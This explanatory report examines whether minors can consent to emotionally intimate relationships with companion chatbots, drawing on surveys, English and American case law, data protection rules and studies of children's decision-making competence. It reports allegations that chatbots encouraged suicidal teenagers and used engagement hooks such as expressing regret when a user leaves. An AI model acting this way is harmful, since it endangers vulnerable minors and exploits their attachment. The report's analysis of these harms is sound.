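# Minors' capacity to consent to emotionally intimate AI relationships

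## What a minor agrees to when a chatbot becomes a companion

Many children and teenagers now repeatedly use chatbots that they confide in, feel attached to, or treat as friends or partners. This report calls such use an emotionally intimate relationship. Whether minors (people under 18, unless a law sets another age) can consent to one is a question in law and bioethics, and it is unclear how much weight, if any, their agreement should carry.

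### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a human and can sustain a social relationship over many conversations. It maintains a persona, a consistent character with its own manner. Most have persistent memory, which means they use earlier conversations in later ones. If a user mentions a sick grandmother on Monday, the chatbot can ask about her on Thursday. The system also produces first-person statements of affection, and some services send unprompted messages or questions.

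A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates likely text from patterns in a vast body of writing. It produces kind words without human understanding or experience. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, calls this emulated empathy. The study also lists features that keep a conversation going: replies that end in a follow-up question, or a line such as "I'll miss you" when the user tries to leave.

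Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, market their chatbots for company or romance. Others sell a general assistant that users turn into a companion. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a continuum from homework help, through rehearsing a difficult conversation, to seeking comfort, and a teenager can move along it in a single thread. JCOTS cites a six-month interview study in which participants often experienced "relational drift", starting with a task and ending up in something more intimate. In a 2025 British survey that JCOTS also cites, 78% of teenage users named ChatGPT as their preferred companion. A definition based on marketing would therefore miss most of the use that matters, so "companion chatbot" here means any system that can serve as a companion, however it is marketed.

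### How many minors confide in chatbots

The most recent detailed American figures come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17.

| Age | Have used a chatbot (all children) | Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users) | Have practised conversations or social skills (AI users) | Have sought advice about their future or goals (AI users) |
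|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 58% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 13–15 | 71% | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| 16–17 | 77% | 48% | 50% | 64% |

These percentages include children who have done these things only once, and regular confiding is rarer. Among AI users of all ages in the survey, 13% discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least weekly and 5% did so daily. The weekly group is about one in nine of all the children surveyed. Most would still take their feelings to a person first, with 56% choosing a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. But a quarter of those who had discussed feelings with AI said they sometimes feel it understands them better than most people do.

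Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) has lower numbers. In autumn 2025, 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Pew included teenagers who never use AI, and the wording probably explains much of the remaining gap. A girl who asks a chatbot how to answer a friend's angry text has discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of it as emotional support. In Common Sense Media's spring 2025 survey, according to its co-author Robb, 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used AI companions, but only 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that included practising conversation.

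Use also varies by country. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in late 2025 for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026). About 30% of the Americans and 34% of the Brazilians often used chatbots to socialise, compared with 13% of the French, and almost the same shares often used them to express thoughts and feelings. In the United States, 46% of boys and 33% of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. In a British survey by the charity Internet Matters, reported by Neugnot-Cerioli, 35% of children aged 9 to 17 felt that chatting with a chatbot was like talking to a friend, as did 50% of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

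### The Setzer and Raine cases

Two deaths brought these relationships to wide public attention. One was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court. According to a summary of her complaint by Lee, who writes on AI and the law, Garcia alleges that her son talked with the service's characters at length over many months, that the conversations included sexualised role-play and discussion of self-harm, and that a character encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no trial has tested her account.

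Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court that August. Their central allegation is that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him to plan his suicide, according to a press release from lawyers on their side (Tech Justice Law Project, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning*, 2025). In *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, Frattone and Ruggeri (2025) see a gradual change from homework assistant to trusted companion in the published excerpts.

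OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Frattone and Ruggeri report that the company acknowledged its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", which concedes a problem with its safeguards but does not accept liability. Outsiders cannot yet check the excerpts against the full record, because OpenAI gave the court chat transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it said that the family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed and that the court would decide what becomes public (OpenAI, 2025).

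The Raine suit now belongs to a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen such suits in July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation is at an early stage and could last years. In August the judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October eight state attorneys general filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They also allege that its models build dependency by mimicking human emotion and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

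### Capacity, competence and consent

According to the complaints, both boys talked to the chatbots willingly. But consent requires more than willingness, at least in law and bioethics. It is an informed, voluntary authorisation by a competent person that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating without their consent.

Capacity is the degree to which a person has the abilities needed to make a particular decision. Competence is enough capacity for the decision to count as the person's own valid decision. Spriggs (2023) observes in *Children and bioethics* that many writers use the two words interchangeably. The distinction is useful, though, because capacity comes in degrees and competence is a threshold. Doctors and researchers presume that adults are competent and children are not.

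When a child cannot consent, a parent or guardian can authorise something on the child's behalf, which is called parental permission. Spriggs argues that this permission exists to protect the child, not to serve the parent's autonomy. The child may still give assent, which is affirmative agreement that adults seek in a way the child can understand. In research ethics, failing to object does not count as assent. A child's refusal or objection, called dissent, matters even when the child is too young to assent. Under the best interests standard, which governs all of these, decisions about a child should give primary weight to the child's welfare, including the child's own views.

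Spriggs describes critics who consider competence necessary but not sufficient for a child to have decision-making authority. She discusses the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who would balance the child's well-being, the child's interest in learning to govern their own life, and the parents' interest in making decisions about their children. A 15-year-old might therefore reason as well as an adult about a choice and still not have the final say.

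### The elements of consent in one case

The standard account of consent, which Spriggs sets out, requires that a person receive adequate disclosure, understand it, act voluntarily, be competent to decide, and then authorise the thing in question. An invented case helps show what each condition would require of a companion chatbot.

Leah is 14. In September she opens an account with a general AI assistant for help with chemistry. In the third week she mentions that she slept badly because two friends have stopped speaking to her. The reply is kind and ends with a question, which she answers. By November she writes to the assistant every night in bed, and its replies draw on what she has said about her friends and her parents' quarrels. If asked, she would say the assistant is who she confides in.

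Leah received disclosure, if any, in September, when she clicked through the terms of service for an assistant. The terms may have said that the company stores conversations and can use them to improve its models. They could hardly have described the relationship that existed by November, because nobody knew in September that there would be one. A later notice that she is talking to an AI would repeat what she already knows and leave out how much the chatbot's memory holds, who can read it, and why so many of the replies end in a question.

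Understanding means connecting such facts with one's own situation. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% of children knew that what they type to a chatbot might be used for training. Leah may know this too without ever applying it to what she wrote last night about her father. She would also need some idea of what it is like to come to depend on a companion chatbot, which many adults would struggle to imagine.

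No one is forcing Leah to write, but influences short of force can still make a choice less voluntary. The features JCOTS lists may do this: follow-up questions, constant availability, and expressions of regret when a user leaves. Leah's friends are not speaking to her, so the pull is stronger in the weeks when she has the least else to turn to.

Competence is specific to each decision. Leah is surely competent to ask about chemistry or to mention a bad night's sleep, but forming an open-ended emotional attachment is a much larger decision. Under the Gillick competence test in English law, children under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they fully understand what is proposed, but in Leah's case nobody proposed anything.

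That leaves authorisation, and it is hard to find anything Leah did that authorised the chatbot to become a companion. In September she accepted terms for a homework tool. Since then she has only kept writing to it, which is at best evidence that she does not mind. If her parents approved the account, they did so for help with chemistry homework.

So there is no single moment of decision, as there is when a hospital patient signs a form before an operation. Leah's relationship consists of some sixty evenings, each hardly different from the last, and an agreement suited to the first week does not cover the eighth. Asking for consent again when the use changes would require someone to notice the change, and only the company can do that reliably, by analysing the messages whose privacy is part of the problem.

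The company is also the other party to whatever Leah agrees to. She experiences an exchange with a character, but only the company can hold data, make promises or answer to a court. It sets the persona and can change or withdraw it, and JCOTS records grief and distress among users when a product update changed the personality they knew. If Leah's nightly use amounts to an agreement, it roughly allows the company to keep her confidences, use them to shape what she reads next, address her affectionately, and end the arrangement when it likes. It is not obvious that she has agreed to any of these terms.

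### Whether consent is the right test at all

One could argue that consent is the wrong framework here. A sad novel may upset a child for a week, and keeping a diary may feed her brooding. Parents and librarians may have opinions about both, but they do not ask whether she is competent to consent to them. Consent is needed when one person wants to do something to another that they may not do without permission, but Leah is the one acting when she confides in a chatbot.

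Medical practice gives this objection some support. Spriggs notes that clinicians need consent before a substantial intervention, and that questions about the child's own consent, apart from the parents', usually arise only in exceptional circumstances. Most of what children do doesn't require their consent. Requiring it here would also have a drawback, because a lonely 14-year-old would have to satisfy someone that she was mature enough before she could tell a chatbot her troubles.

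The usual reply is that a companion, unlike a diary, responds, remembers and serves its operator's interests. The third difference matters most. A school friend also responds and remembers, and friendships also form without a clear decision, yet we don't expect a 14-year-old to give informed consent to one. Leah can see her friends' interests and push back, but she can't see the company's, and the company decides how the affectionate voice will behave. JCOTS warns that a commercial chatbot may put engagement ahead of safety where revenue depends on engagement. It adds that harmful features can arise without anyone intending them. The states' charge that OpenAI used emotional mimicry to manipulate its users is so far only an allegation. The reply therefore rests more on a plausible account of incentives than on proof about any one product.

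Even if that account is right, the reply applies only to some of the company's acts. The company needs someone's authorisation to store and reuse what a child confides and, arguably, to simulate attachment to keep her talking. That doesn't mean Leah needs anyone's permission to write down how she feels. The case for requiring consent also weakens as a chatbot has fewer of these features. One that forgets each conversation, claims no feelings, and belongs to an operator with nothing to gain from long sessions is similar to a diary that answers.

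Valid consent does not make a dangerous chatbot safe, just as a child's consent would not make a faulty car seat safe. The Raines base their suit on defective design and failure to warn, and neither claim requires showing that Adam never agreed to use ChatGPT. Consent matters for acts that would be acceptable if the right person allowed them. For a 14-year-old, that person might be the child or a parent, though for some of those acts there may be no one who can give permission.

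## How the law decides whether a minor can consent

The law has no general test of when a minor's agreement counts. A 15-year-old girl in England may be able to consent to an operation and to an app's use of her data. But she can cancel most of the contracts she makes, and if she agrees to sex with an adult, the adult still commits a crime. Nobody wrote these rules for companion chatbots, but lawmakers and judges tend to borrow from existing rules.

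The ages vary by country as well as by decision. A Dutch 12-year-old has a say in her own surgery but can't consent to an app processing her data until she is 16.

| Age at which a minor's own agreement is generally enough | Medical treatment | Data processing by online services | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 16, or earlier if Gillick competent | 13 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 16 (from 12 jointly with parents) | 16 | 16 |
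| Denmark | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| United States | Usually 18, with many state exceptions | 13 under federal law | 16 to 18, depending on the state |

### Individual assessment: the Gillick case

In 1980 the British health department told doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, went to court to have this guidance declared unlawful. The House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

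Lord Scarman, one of the majority, held that parents lose the right to decide about a child's medical treatment once the child has enough intelligence and maturity "to understand fully what is proposed". Whether a child has reached that point is a question of fact. His standard is high. A girl who wants the contraceptive pill must understand the doctor's advice and be mature enough to appreciate the moral and family questions, the emotional effects of pregnancy and its termination, and the health risks of sex at her age.

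The judges reasoned that parental authority exists for the child's benefit, so it shrinks as the child needs it less. Lord Fraser thought it close to absurd to say that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman accepted that a fixed age would make the law more certain, but found it artificial because children grow up gradually.

A similar standard for companion chatbots would demand a lot of Leah, the 14-year-old in the invented case. Besides knowing that she is talking to software, she would have to appreciate how months of nightly confiding might affect her friendships and her relationship with her parents, and how she might feel if the company changed or withdrew the chatbot.

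### Why a minor's refusal counts for less

In English medical law, a competent minor's consent carries more weight than her refusal. *Re R (A Minor)* (1992) concerned a 15-year-old girl who refused medication and whose capacity came and went. The Court of Appeal held that a court could override her refusal. It soon applied the same principle to a 16-year-old with anorexia in *Re W (a minor) (medical treatment: courts jurisdiction)*. According to The Independent's law report, *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992), the judges held that both parents and courts can consent to treatment that a minor over 16 has refused. They also said in *Re W* that a court should start with "a strong predilection" to follow a competent 16- or 17-year-old's wishes.

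Lord Donaldson, who presided in both cases, compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from legal claims. The doctor needs only one, and a competent minor, a parent or a court can supply it. On this view, a minor's consent lets the doctor go ahead with treatment the doctor already believes is good for her, but it does not give her control over what happens.

*Re W* is still the leading case. In 2021 two teenage Jehovah's Witnesses argued that the law should presume in favour of a mature minor's decision to refuse blood transfusions, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that a judge must weigh the preservation of life against the young person's autonomy and decide according to their welfare.

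Courts sometimes supervise a minor's consent too. In 2026 a 15-year-old with leukaemia agreed to gruelling treatment, but the judge still declared that it was in her best interests, partly in case she changed her mind. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) suggests that Gillick may be "crumbling as a meaningful concept". The psychiatrist in the case presumed that the girl was competent unless something showed otherwise, whereas doctors traditionally expected children under 16 to prove their competence.

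### Whether some decisions are beyond most children

In 2020 a lower court considered whether children with gender dysphoria could consent to puberty blockers. It thought a child under 14 was highly unlikely to be able to consent, and doubted that a child of 14 or 15 could. It argued that more information would not always help, because a child may understand what infertility is without being able to grasp what it would mean to her as an adult.

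In *Bell v Tavistock* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned this guidance. It held that, under Gillick, clinicians decide whether each patient is competent, and that judges should not generalise about what children of a given age can understand.

The lower court's argument applies quite well to emotional attachment, since dependence is hard to imagine in advance. But the Court of Appeal's objection applies too, because some 14-year-olds may be able to imagine it.

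The ruling does not prevent a legislature from setting an age. Lord Scarman said that fixed limits, if society wants them, should come from legislation. The British government has since restricted puberty blockers for under-18s on safety grounds, and the restriction applies even to a patient who can show that she is competent.

### Gillick outside medicine

Gillick may not apply to companion chatbots. In *Re S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana)* (2025), the Court of Appeal heard the case of a teenage boy who wanted to come home after his parents tricked him into moving to Ghana. Everyone accepted that he was Gillick competent, but the court said this had no direct legal effect because the Gillick decision is limited to medical treatment. In other contexts, "Gillick competent" is a convenient label for a young person whose wishes deserve more weight.

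The Transparency Project's *14 year old boy taken to Ghana appeal judgment* calls this limit controversial and notes that the outcome of the case did not depend on it. In 2017 another judge had used the Gillick test to decide whether a mother under 16 could consent to her baby's adoption.

In *Gillick competence*, Lewis applies the limit to psychologists. Doctors treat patients for the patients' benefit, but researchers run studies to produce general knowledge. Lewis therefore concludes that nobody under 18 in England and Wales can consent to research on their own, and that the decision belongs to whoever has parental responsibility. In Scotland, however, a child under 16 who understands a study can agree to take part.

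A companion chatbot resembles research in that the company runs it for its own purposes, even if the user benefits. But Lewis's fallback to parental responsibility can't sensibly cover everything a teenager does outside a clinic, since a 15-year-old doesn't need a parent's legal authority to make a friend.

### The American mature minor doctrine

Some American states have a similar rule, called the mature minor doctrine. In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a girl of 17 had been mature enough to agree to treatment for back pain without her parents' consent. The court adopted an old guideline, the "rule of sevens". Under this rule, children younger than 7 have no capacity to consent. The law presumes that children from 7 to 14 lack capacity and that those over 14 have it, but evidence about the particular child can overturn either presumption.

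*In re E.G.* (1989) gave mature minors in Illinois more power to refuse medical treatment than they have under English law. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a 17-year-old with leukaemia could refuse blood transfusions if a judge found clear and convincing evidence of her maturity. Even then, the judge had to weigh her wishes against other interests, including her parents'.

Many states also let minors consent to particular services, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections, because some teenagers would go without care if they had to tell their parents. The British guidance that Gillick challenged rested on the same concern. This concern is probably the best argument from medical law for letting a teenager use a supportive chatbot without a parent's permission, but it only works if the chatbot provides help that the teenager would otherwise miss.

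### Who would assess the child

If a legislature borrowed the *Gillick* test for chatbots, someone would have to apply it. In medicine, doctors do, and the judges in *Gillick* trusted them to. Lord Scarman pointed to a trained profession with a strict ethical code and severe penalties for abuse. In *Bell*, the Court of Appeal added that patients can sue clinicians who treat them without informed consent.

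The operator of a companion chatbot does not belong to such a profession, and it gains a user each time it finds a child competent. It could set a quiz or have the chatbot ask questions, but it would still be judging the answers itself. Even in hospitals, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) would leave the assessment to clinicians. *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* proposes that language models explain treatments to young patients, but it excludes judgements of competence as too nuanced and legally sensitive.

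The doctor in Gillick also had to judge much more than competence. Lord Fraser said that a doctor could give a girl contraceptive advice or treatment without her parents' knowledge if satisfied that:

1. she would understand the advice;
2. the doctor could not persuade her to tell her parents or let the doctor tell them;
3. she was very likely to have sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health was likely to suffer without the advice or treatment;
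5. her best interests required the doctor to provide it without parental consent.

Only the first condition is about what the girl understands. To meet the others in Leah's case, the operator would have to urge her to tell her parents about the chatbot. It would then have to conclude that she would go on confiding in chatbots anyway and that her health would suffer without this one. A counselling service with trained staff might be able to judge this, but a company that knows Leah only through her messages could not do so reliably, and it has a financial reason to decide that the conditions are met.

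Professionals may not be neutral either. In *Bell*, the lower court had a "strong impression" that clinics almost never turned a child away for lack of competence. They seemed to keep explaining until the child was competent or left the service. The Court of Appeal criticised the lower court for basing findings on impressions, but it also mentioned a 2021 report by the health regulator that criticised aspects of how the referring clinic obtained consent.

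Medicine therefore relies less on assessors being neutral than on outsiders who can check and punish them. A law could create something similar for chatbots, with independent assessors or audits. But interviewing millions of teenagers individually seems impractical, and recording interviews about their emotional lives would create a new privacy problem.

### Fixed ages for medical decisions

A fixed age avoids most of this work. In Denmark, patients can consent to treatment from the age of 15. Their parents still receive information and take part in the decision. If the clinician finds that the patient cannot understand the consequences, the parents decide. In the Netherlands, children aged 12 to 15 and their parents must generally both agree to treatment. A doctor can go ahead without the parents' agreement if the treatment would prevent serious harm, or if the child still wants it after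 careful thought. From 16, patients decide alone.

*Between protection and autonomy* (Reingold, Macías Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares three Latin American countries' different rules on when minors can consent to abortion. Mexico lowered the age of consent in specific circumstances, Argentina created age brackets with increasing autonomy, and Colombia removed age limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court reasoned that two minors of the same age may differ in their capacity to decide for themselves, so age can only be a reference point.

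A chatbot company can apply a fixed age much more easily than the Gillick test, because it has to establish only how old a user is, which is already difficult, and not how well she understands. But a fixed age excludes some mature 14-year-olds who could have made the choice and admits some 16-year-olds who can't handle it. Danish and Dutch doctors can correct for this because they meet the patient. A chatbot company that applied the same ages without meeting its users would lack that safeguard.

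### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) does not set an age for medical or digital consent. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' role in guiding a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Adults should step back as the child becomes more able to exercise their rights. Under Article 12, a child who can form views has the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity.

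Article 12 gives children the right to be heard. This right has no minimum age, so a 7-year-old has it, but it does not give a child the final say. The duty in Article 3 to consider the child's best interests also applies.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, has warned governments against using immaturity as a pretext, describing evolving capacities as "a positive and enabling process, not an excuse for authoritarian practices" (quoted in Reingold and colleagues). In 2016 it recommended that states presume adolescents competent to seek sexual and reproductive health services. Its 2021 guidance on the digital environment applies the principle of evolving capacities online, where children often act without adult supervision and the risks and opportunities change with age.

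The Convention seems to require governments to consult teenagers before regulating companion chatbots, and to have a reason for treating a 17-year-old like a 9-year-old. It also allows protection to continue through the later teens. Frattone and Ruggeri point out that the British Children's Code, a set of data protection standards for online services, recognises growing autonomy but still protects users of 16 and 17. It would be a stretch to derive a right to a companion chatbot from the Convention or from the Committee's presumption of competence, which concerns health care that young people might otherwise avoid. The United States, where many of the largest chatbot companies are based, has not ratified the Convention and so is not bound by it.

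### Contracts and terms of service

In both English and American law, minors can make contracts but can usually cancel them, while the adult or company on the other side remains bound. The main exceptions are contracts for necessaries, such as food and clothing, and in England contracts of employment or training that benefit the minor. The rule protects young people from their own inexperience and from adults who would exploit it. The right to cancel does not depend on how well the minor understood the contract.

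American courts have applied the rule to online services with mixed results. In 2012 a federal court in California let children pursue a claim that they could cancel purchases they had made on Facebook. The same year, a federal court in Illinois held that teenagers could not keep using Facebook while canceling only the clause about where users must sue.

When Leah clicked "accept" in September, then, she probably made an agreement she can cancel. That could matter in a lawsuit, for instance if the terms limited the company's liability. But the agreement remains in force until she cancels it, which a teenager who feels close to a chatbot has little reason to do. Contract law therefore limits how far the company can rely on her click without stopping it from building the relationship. Cancelling also works well only for things that can be given back. Leah can get a refund on a subscription,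 but she can't take back what she confided over sixty evenings, and cancelling won't end her attachment.

### Consent to data processing

In practice, the most important age threshold comes from data protection law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 US law, applies to online services that are aimed at children or know that a user is a child. These services generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from anyone under 13. Many services therefore set 13 as their minimum age. Frattone and Ruggeri note that COPPA did not cover Adam Raine, because he was 16.

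In the European Union, Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which a child can consent to a company's use of their data at 16, but allows member states to lower it to 13. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check this. This rule applies only when the company relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data, and the GDPR provides other bases, such as the company's legitimate interests. According to the regulation's preamble, preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need parental consent.

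These ages apply only to consent to data processing, which covers the collection and use of information for stated purposes, and not to every way a young person might use a chatbot. Leah could agree that a company may store her chemistry questions without agreeing to become attached to anything. A companion that ran entirely on her own phone and sent nothing to the company could still tell her every night that it had missed her, and she would then have a relationship with it without any company data processing to consent to.

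Article 8 of the GDPR does not change national contract law, so the age at which a minor can consent to data processing does not settle whether she can accept the terms of service, let alone whether she can agree to an emotional bond. Data law still gives her some influence over the relationship, because if she has her stored conversations deleted, the chatbot can no longer draw on them.

### Sexual consent and positions of trust

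In sexual offences law, an adult cannot rely on the agreement of a minor below a set age, however well the minor understands what they are agreeing to. In England that age is 16. An adult who has sex with a 15-year-old commits an offence unless the adult reasonably believed that the child was at least 16. If the child is under 13, that belief is no defence.

Lord Fraser noted in Gillick that a girl under 16 could give real consent to sex, so that the man was not guilty of rape. The man still committed another crime, though the girl, as the law then stood, did not. The age-of-consent rule puts the responsibility on the adult. Courts don't have to examine each girl's maturity, and an adult gains nothing by deciding that a particular 14-year-old is unusually mature.

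A second rule applies to people old enough to consent. In England, 16- and 17-year-olds can generally agree to sex, but not with an adult in a position of trust over them, such as a teacher or a care worker in their children's home. Parliament added sports coaches and religious leaders in 2022. Prosecutors don't have to show that the adult applied pressure. A pupil's agreement to sex with her teacher is invalid because of the teacher's power over her, even though she is competent to agree to sex with someone else.

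The rule is an attractive model for companion chatbots because, if the operator is enough like a teacher, nobody needs to assess Leah. The comparison is fairly strong for sexual role-play with a minor, even though the offences concern human adults. It is less clear for a chatbot that only listens, remembers and says it cares.

The company certainly has more power than Leah, since it holds her confidences and controls the persona. But the chatbot has no authority over her, and in principle she can close the app. A teacher, by contrast, can lower a pupil's marks or punish her, and she can't avoid the teacher without leaving the class. The harm of sexual abuse is also much better established than the harm of becoming attached to a chatbot.

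The law on positions of trust also forbids only sexual activity. A pupil may confide in a teacher every week about her parents' divorce, and many people would call that good teaching. Schools control the risks with rules that require teachers to avoid secret private contact and to report when a child is in danger. If applied consistently, the analogy leads to duties for the stronger party rather than a ban on non-sexual intimacy. It also means the company cannot excuse a breach of those duties by saying that the child agreed.

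### The argument from family law

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She rejects the idea that relationships are too private for the law to regulate. Family law already supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones, because people need attachment and attachment makes them vulnerable. She accepts that a chatbot does not return the user's feelings. But the user still experiences a relationship, and she thinks the vulnerability is real enough for the state to have an interest in it.

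She argues mainly that the law should shift the balance of power between technology companies and their users, as family law often has to do when an imbalance allows a harmful relationship to continue. The options she mentions range from warning labels to required design features for products that minors can use. She would also consider some form of gatekeeping for chatbots sold as therapy, since human therapists need a licence whatever the age of their clients.

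The parallel is imperfect. Spouses and parents owe legal duties to each other or their children, and courts often try to preserve the relationship while making it safer. A company has no comparable duties to Leah unless a legislature creates them. On the other hand, legislators have to be more careful when they intervene in families, because family life has a stronger claim to privacy than a company's design choices do.

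Huntington observes that people accept regulation more readily when it protects minors. But her argument about power applies to a lonely 40-year-old as well as to Leah. It supports limits on what companies may do to users of any age, but it doesn't establish where an age limit should fall.

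## What tests of children's decision-making show

A legislature setting an age limit for companion chatbots could start from evidence on how well children of different ages make decisions. Researchers have collected such evidence for more than forty years, mostly by interviewing children about medical treatment or research. Many 12-year-olds handle these medical decisions better than their legal status suggests. It is harder to say what this means for Leah, because doctors explain a drug trial to a child before it starts, and nobody explained to her what a relationship with a chatbot could involve.

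### The four abilities

The most widely used tests come from two American researchers, Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum. Their interviews, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools, include one version for treatment and another for clinical research. Both cover four abilities:

1. understanding the facts that a doctor or researcher has explained;
2. appreciating that these facts apply to oneself;
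3. reasoning, which means comparing the options and their consequences;
4. expressing a choice.

Appreciation is the least obvious of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an old woman with gangrenous feet whose surgeons told her she might die without an amputation. She could repeat the warning but kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood what the surgeons had said but did not believe it applied to her.

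In the research version, the interviewer explains a study in short pieces and checks that the person has followed. The interviewer then asks how taking part would affect the person and why they would or wouldn't do it. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes. The ratings depend on how the person thinks about the decision, whatever they decide, which is useful when assessing children. *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier research in which doctors tended to judge a child competent when the child's decision matched the doctor's own view of the child's best interests.

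### Early comparisons with adults

The best-known early study is Weithorn and Campbell's *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982). They gave hypothetical treatment decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds generally performed as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, although they often chose sensible treatments. Billick, Burgert and colleagues summarise the study in *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics*.

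Campaigners in the United States used findings like these to argue that teenagers should be able to decide about abortion for themselves. Scott, Reppucci and Woolard (1995), in *Evaluating Adolescent Decision Making in Legal Contexts*, thought the campaigners exaggerated the evidence. Only a handful of studies had compared teenagers with adults on decisions that matter in law. Most of these had few participants, and many used invented cases in a laboratory.

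The early researchers also relied on the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory that children reach a general stage of abstract reasoning between about 11 and 14. By 1995 most psychologists thought instead that similar skills develop at different rates in different areas. If they are right, a 14-year-old who scores well on a test of reasoning about illness may still reason badly about a friendship.

### The Dutch hospital study

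*Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* (2015) counts only two studies that tested children on all four abilities. One compared teenagers with anorexia to a healthy group, and the other tested a small group of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

A Dutch team then ran a much larger study. They put the MacArthur research interview into simple language, replaced its text cards with pictures, and added questions about what the child's parents and friends would think of the decision. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014), by Hein, Troost and colleagues, reports the results for 161 hospital patients aged 6 to 18, with an average age of 10.6. The children faced real decisions, because each was eligible for one of 13 clinical studies then under way.

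The team's protocol was to check the interview against the judgements of researchers and experts. The researcher running each clinical study would explain it to the child in the usual way and judge whether the child was competent. Two experts, drawn from child psychiatry, psychology and medical ethics, would watch a video of the conversation and make their own judgements. Within 48 hours the child would have the MacArthur interview, which a panel would rate separately. A child would pass the interview if at least two of three raters thought them competent.

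The experts' judgement, which served as the reference standard, classed 54 of the 161 children as incompetent, and the interview classed 61 that way. The two methods agreed fairly well. In a randomly chosen pair of children, one judged competent by the experts and one judged incompetent, the interview gives the competent child the higher score about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Expert judgement is also fallible. In an American study that the protocol cites, experienced psychiatrists often disagreed about whether the same elderly patients were competent.

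Age predicted the interview result very well. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. Between those ages, either result was possible.

### How many children an age limit would misjudge

The study gives a specificity of 90% for the upper age of 11.2, meaning that 90% of the 61 children whom the interview classed as incompetent were younger than 11.2. A rule that let everyone over that age consent would have wrongly included the other 10%, about six children.

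The share of children over 11.2 who are incompetent depends on how many older children took part, so the 90% figure does not mean that one in ten of them is incompetent. The figure also compares age with the interview results rather than with the experts' own judgement, so any mistakes in the interview carry over into the age limit.

An age cut-off also excludes some competent children. The lower cut-off of 9.6 years had a sensitivity of 90%, so it would have excluded about 10 of the 100 children who passed the interview. The best single cut-off, 10.4 years, would have admitted about 10 of the 61 incompetent children and excluded about 19 of the 100 competent ones. Hospitals can catch some of these mistakes by interviewing children near the cut-off.

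### What predicted competence

In *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (2015), Hein, Troost and colleagues examined which factors might explain the results for the same 161 children. Age accounted for about 56% of the variation in competence, and intelligence accounted for another 13%. Sex, ethnicity, family background and experience of illness added almost nothing. The researchers had expected children who knew more about being ill to decide better. If familiarity doesn't help much, a child who has used chatbots for years may be no better at judging them than a new user, though nobody has tested this.

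The researchers also found no confirmed effect of how risky or complex the decision was. This is only weak evidence that a child who can make a small decision can also make a large one, because only 16 of the children faced a high-risk decision and the researchers call their own categories somewhat arbitrary. Complexity seemed to matter until they took age and the children's other characteristics into account. They suggest that a clear explanation may have cancelled out the difficulty of the harder decisions.

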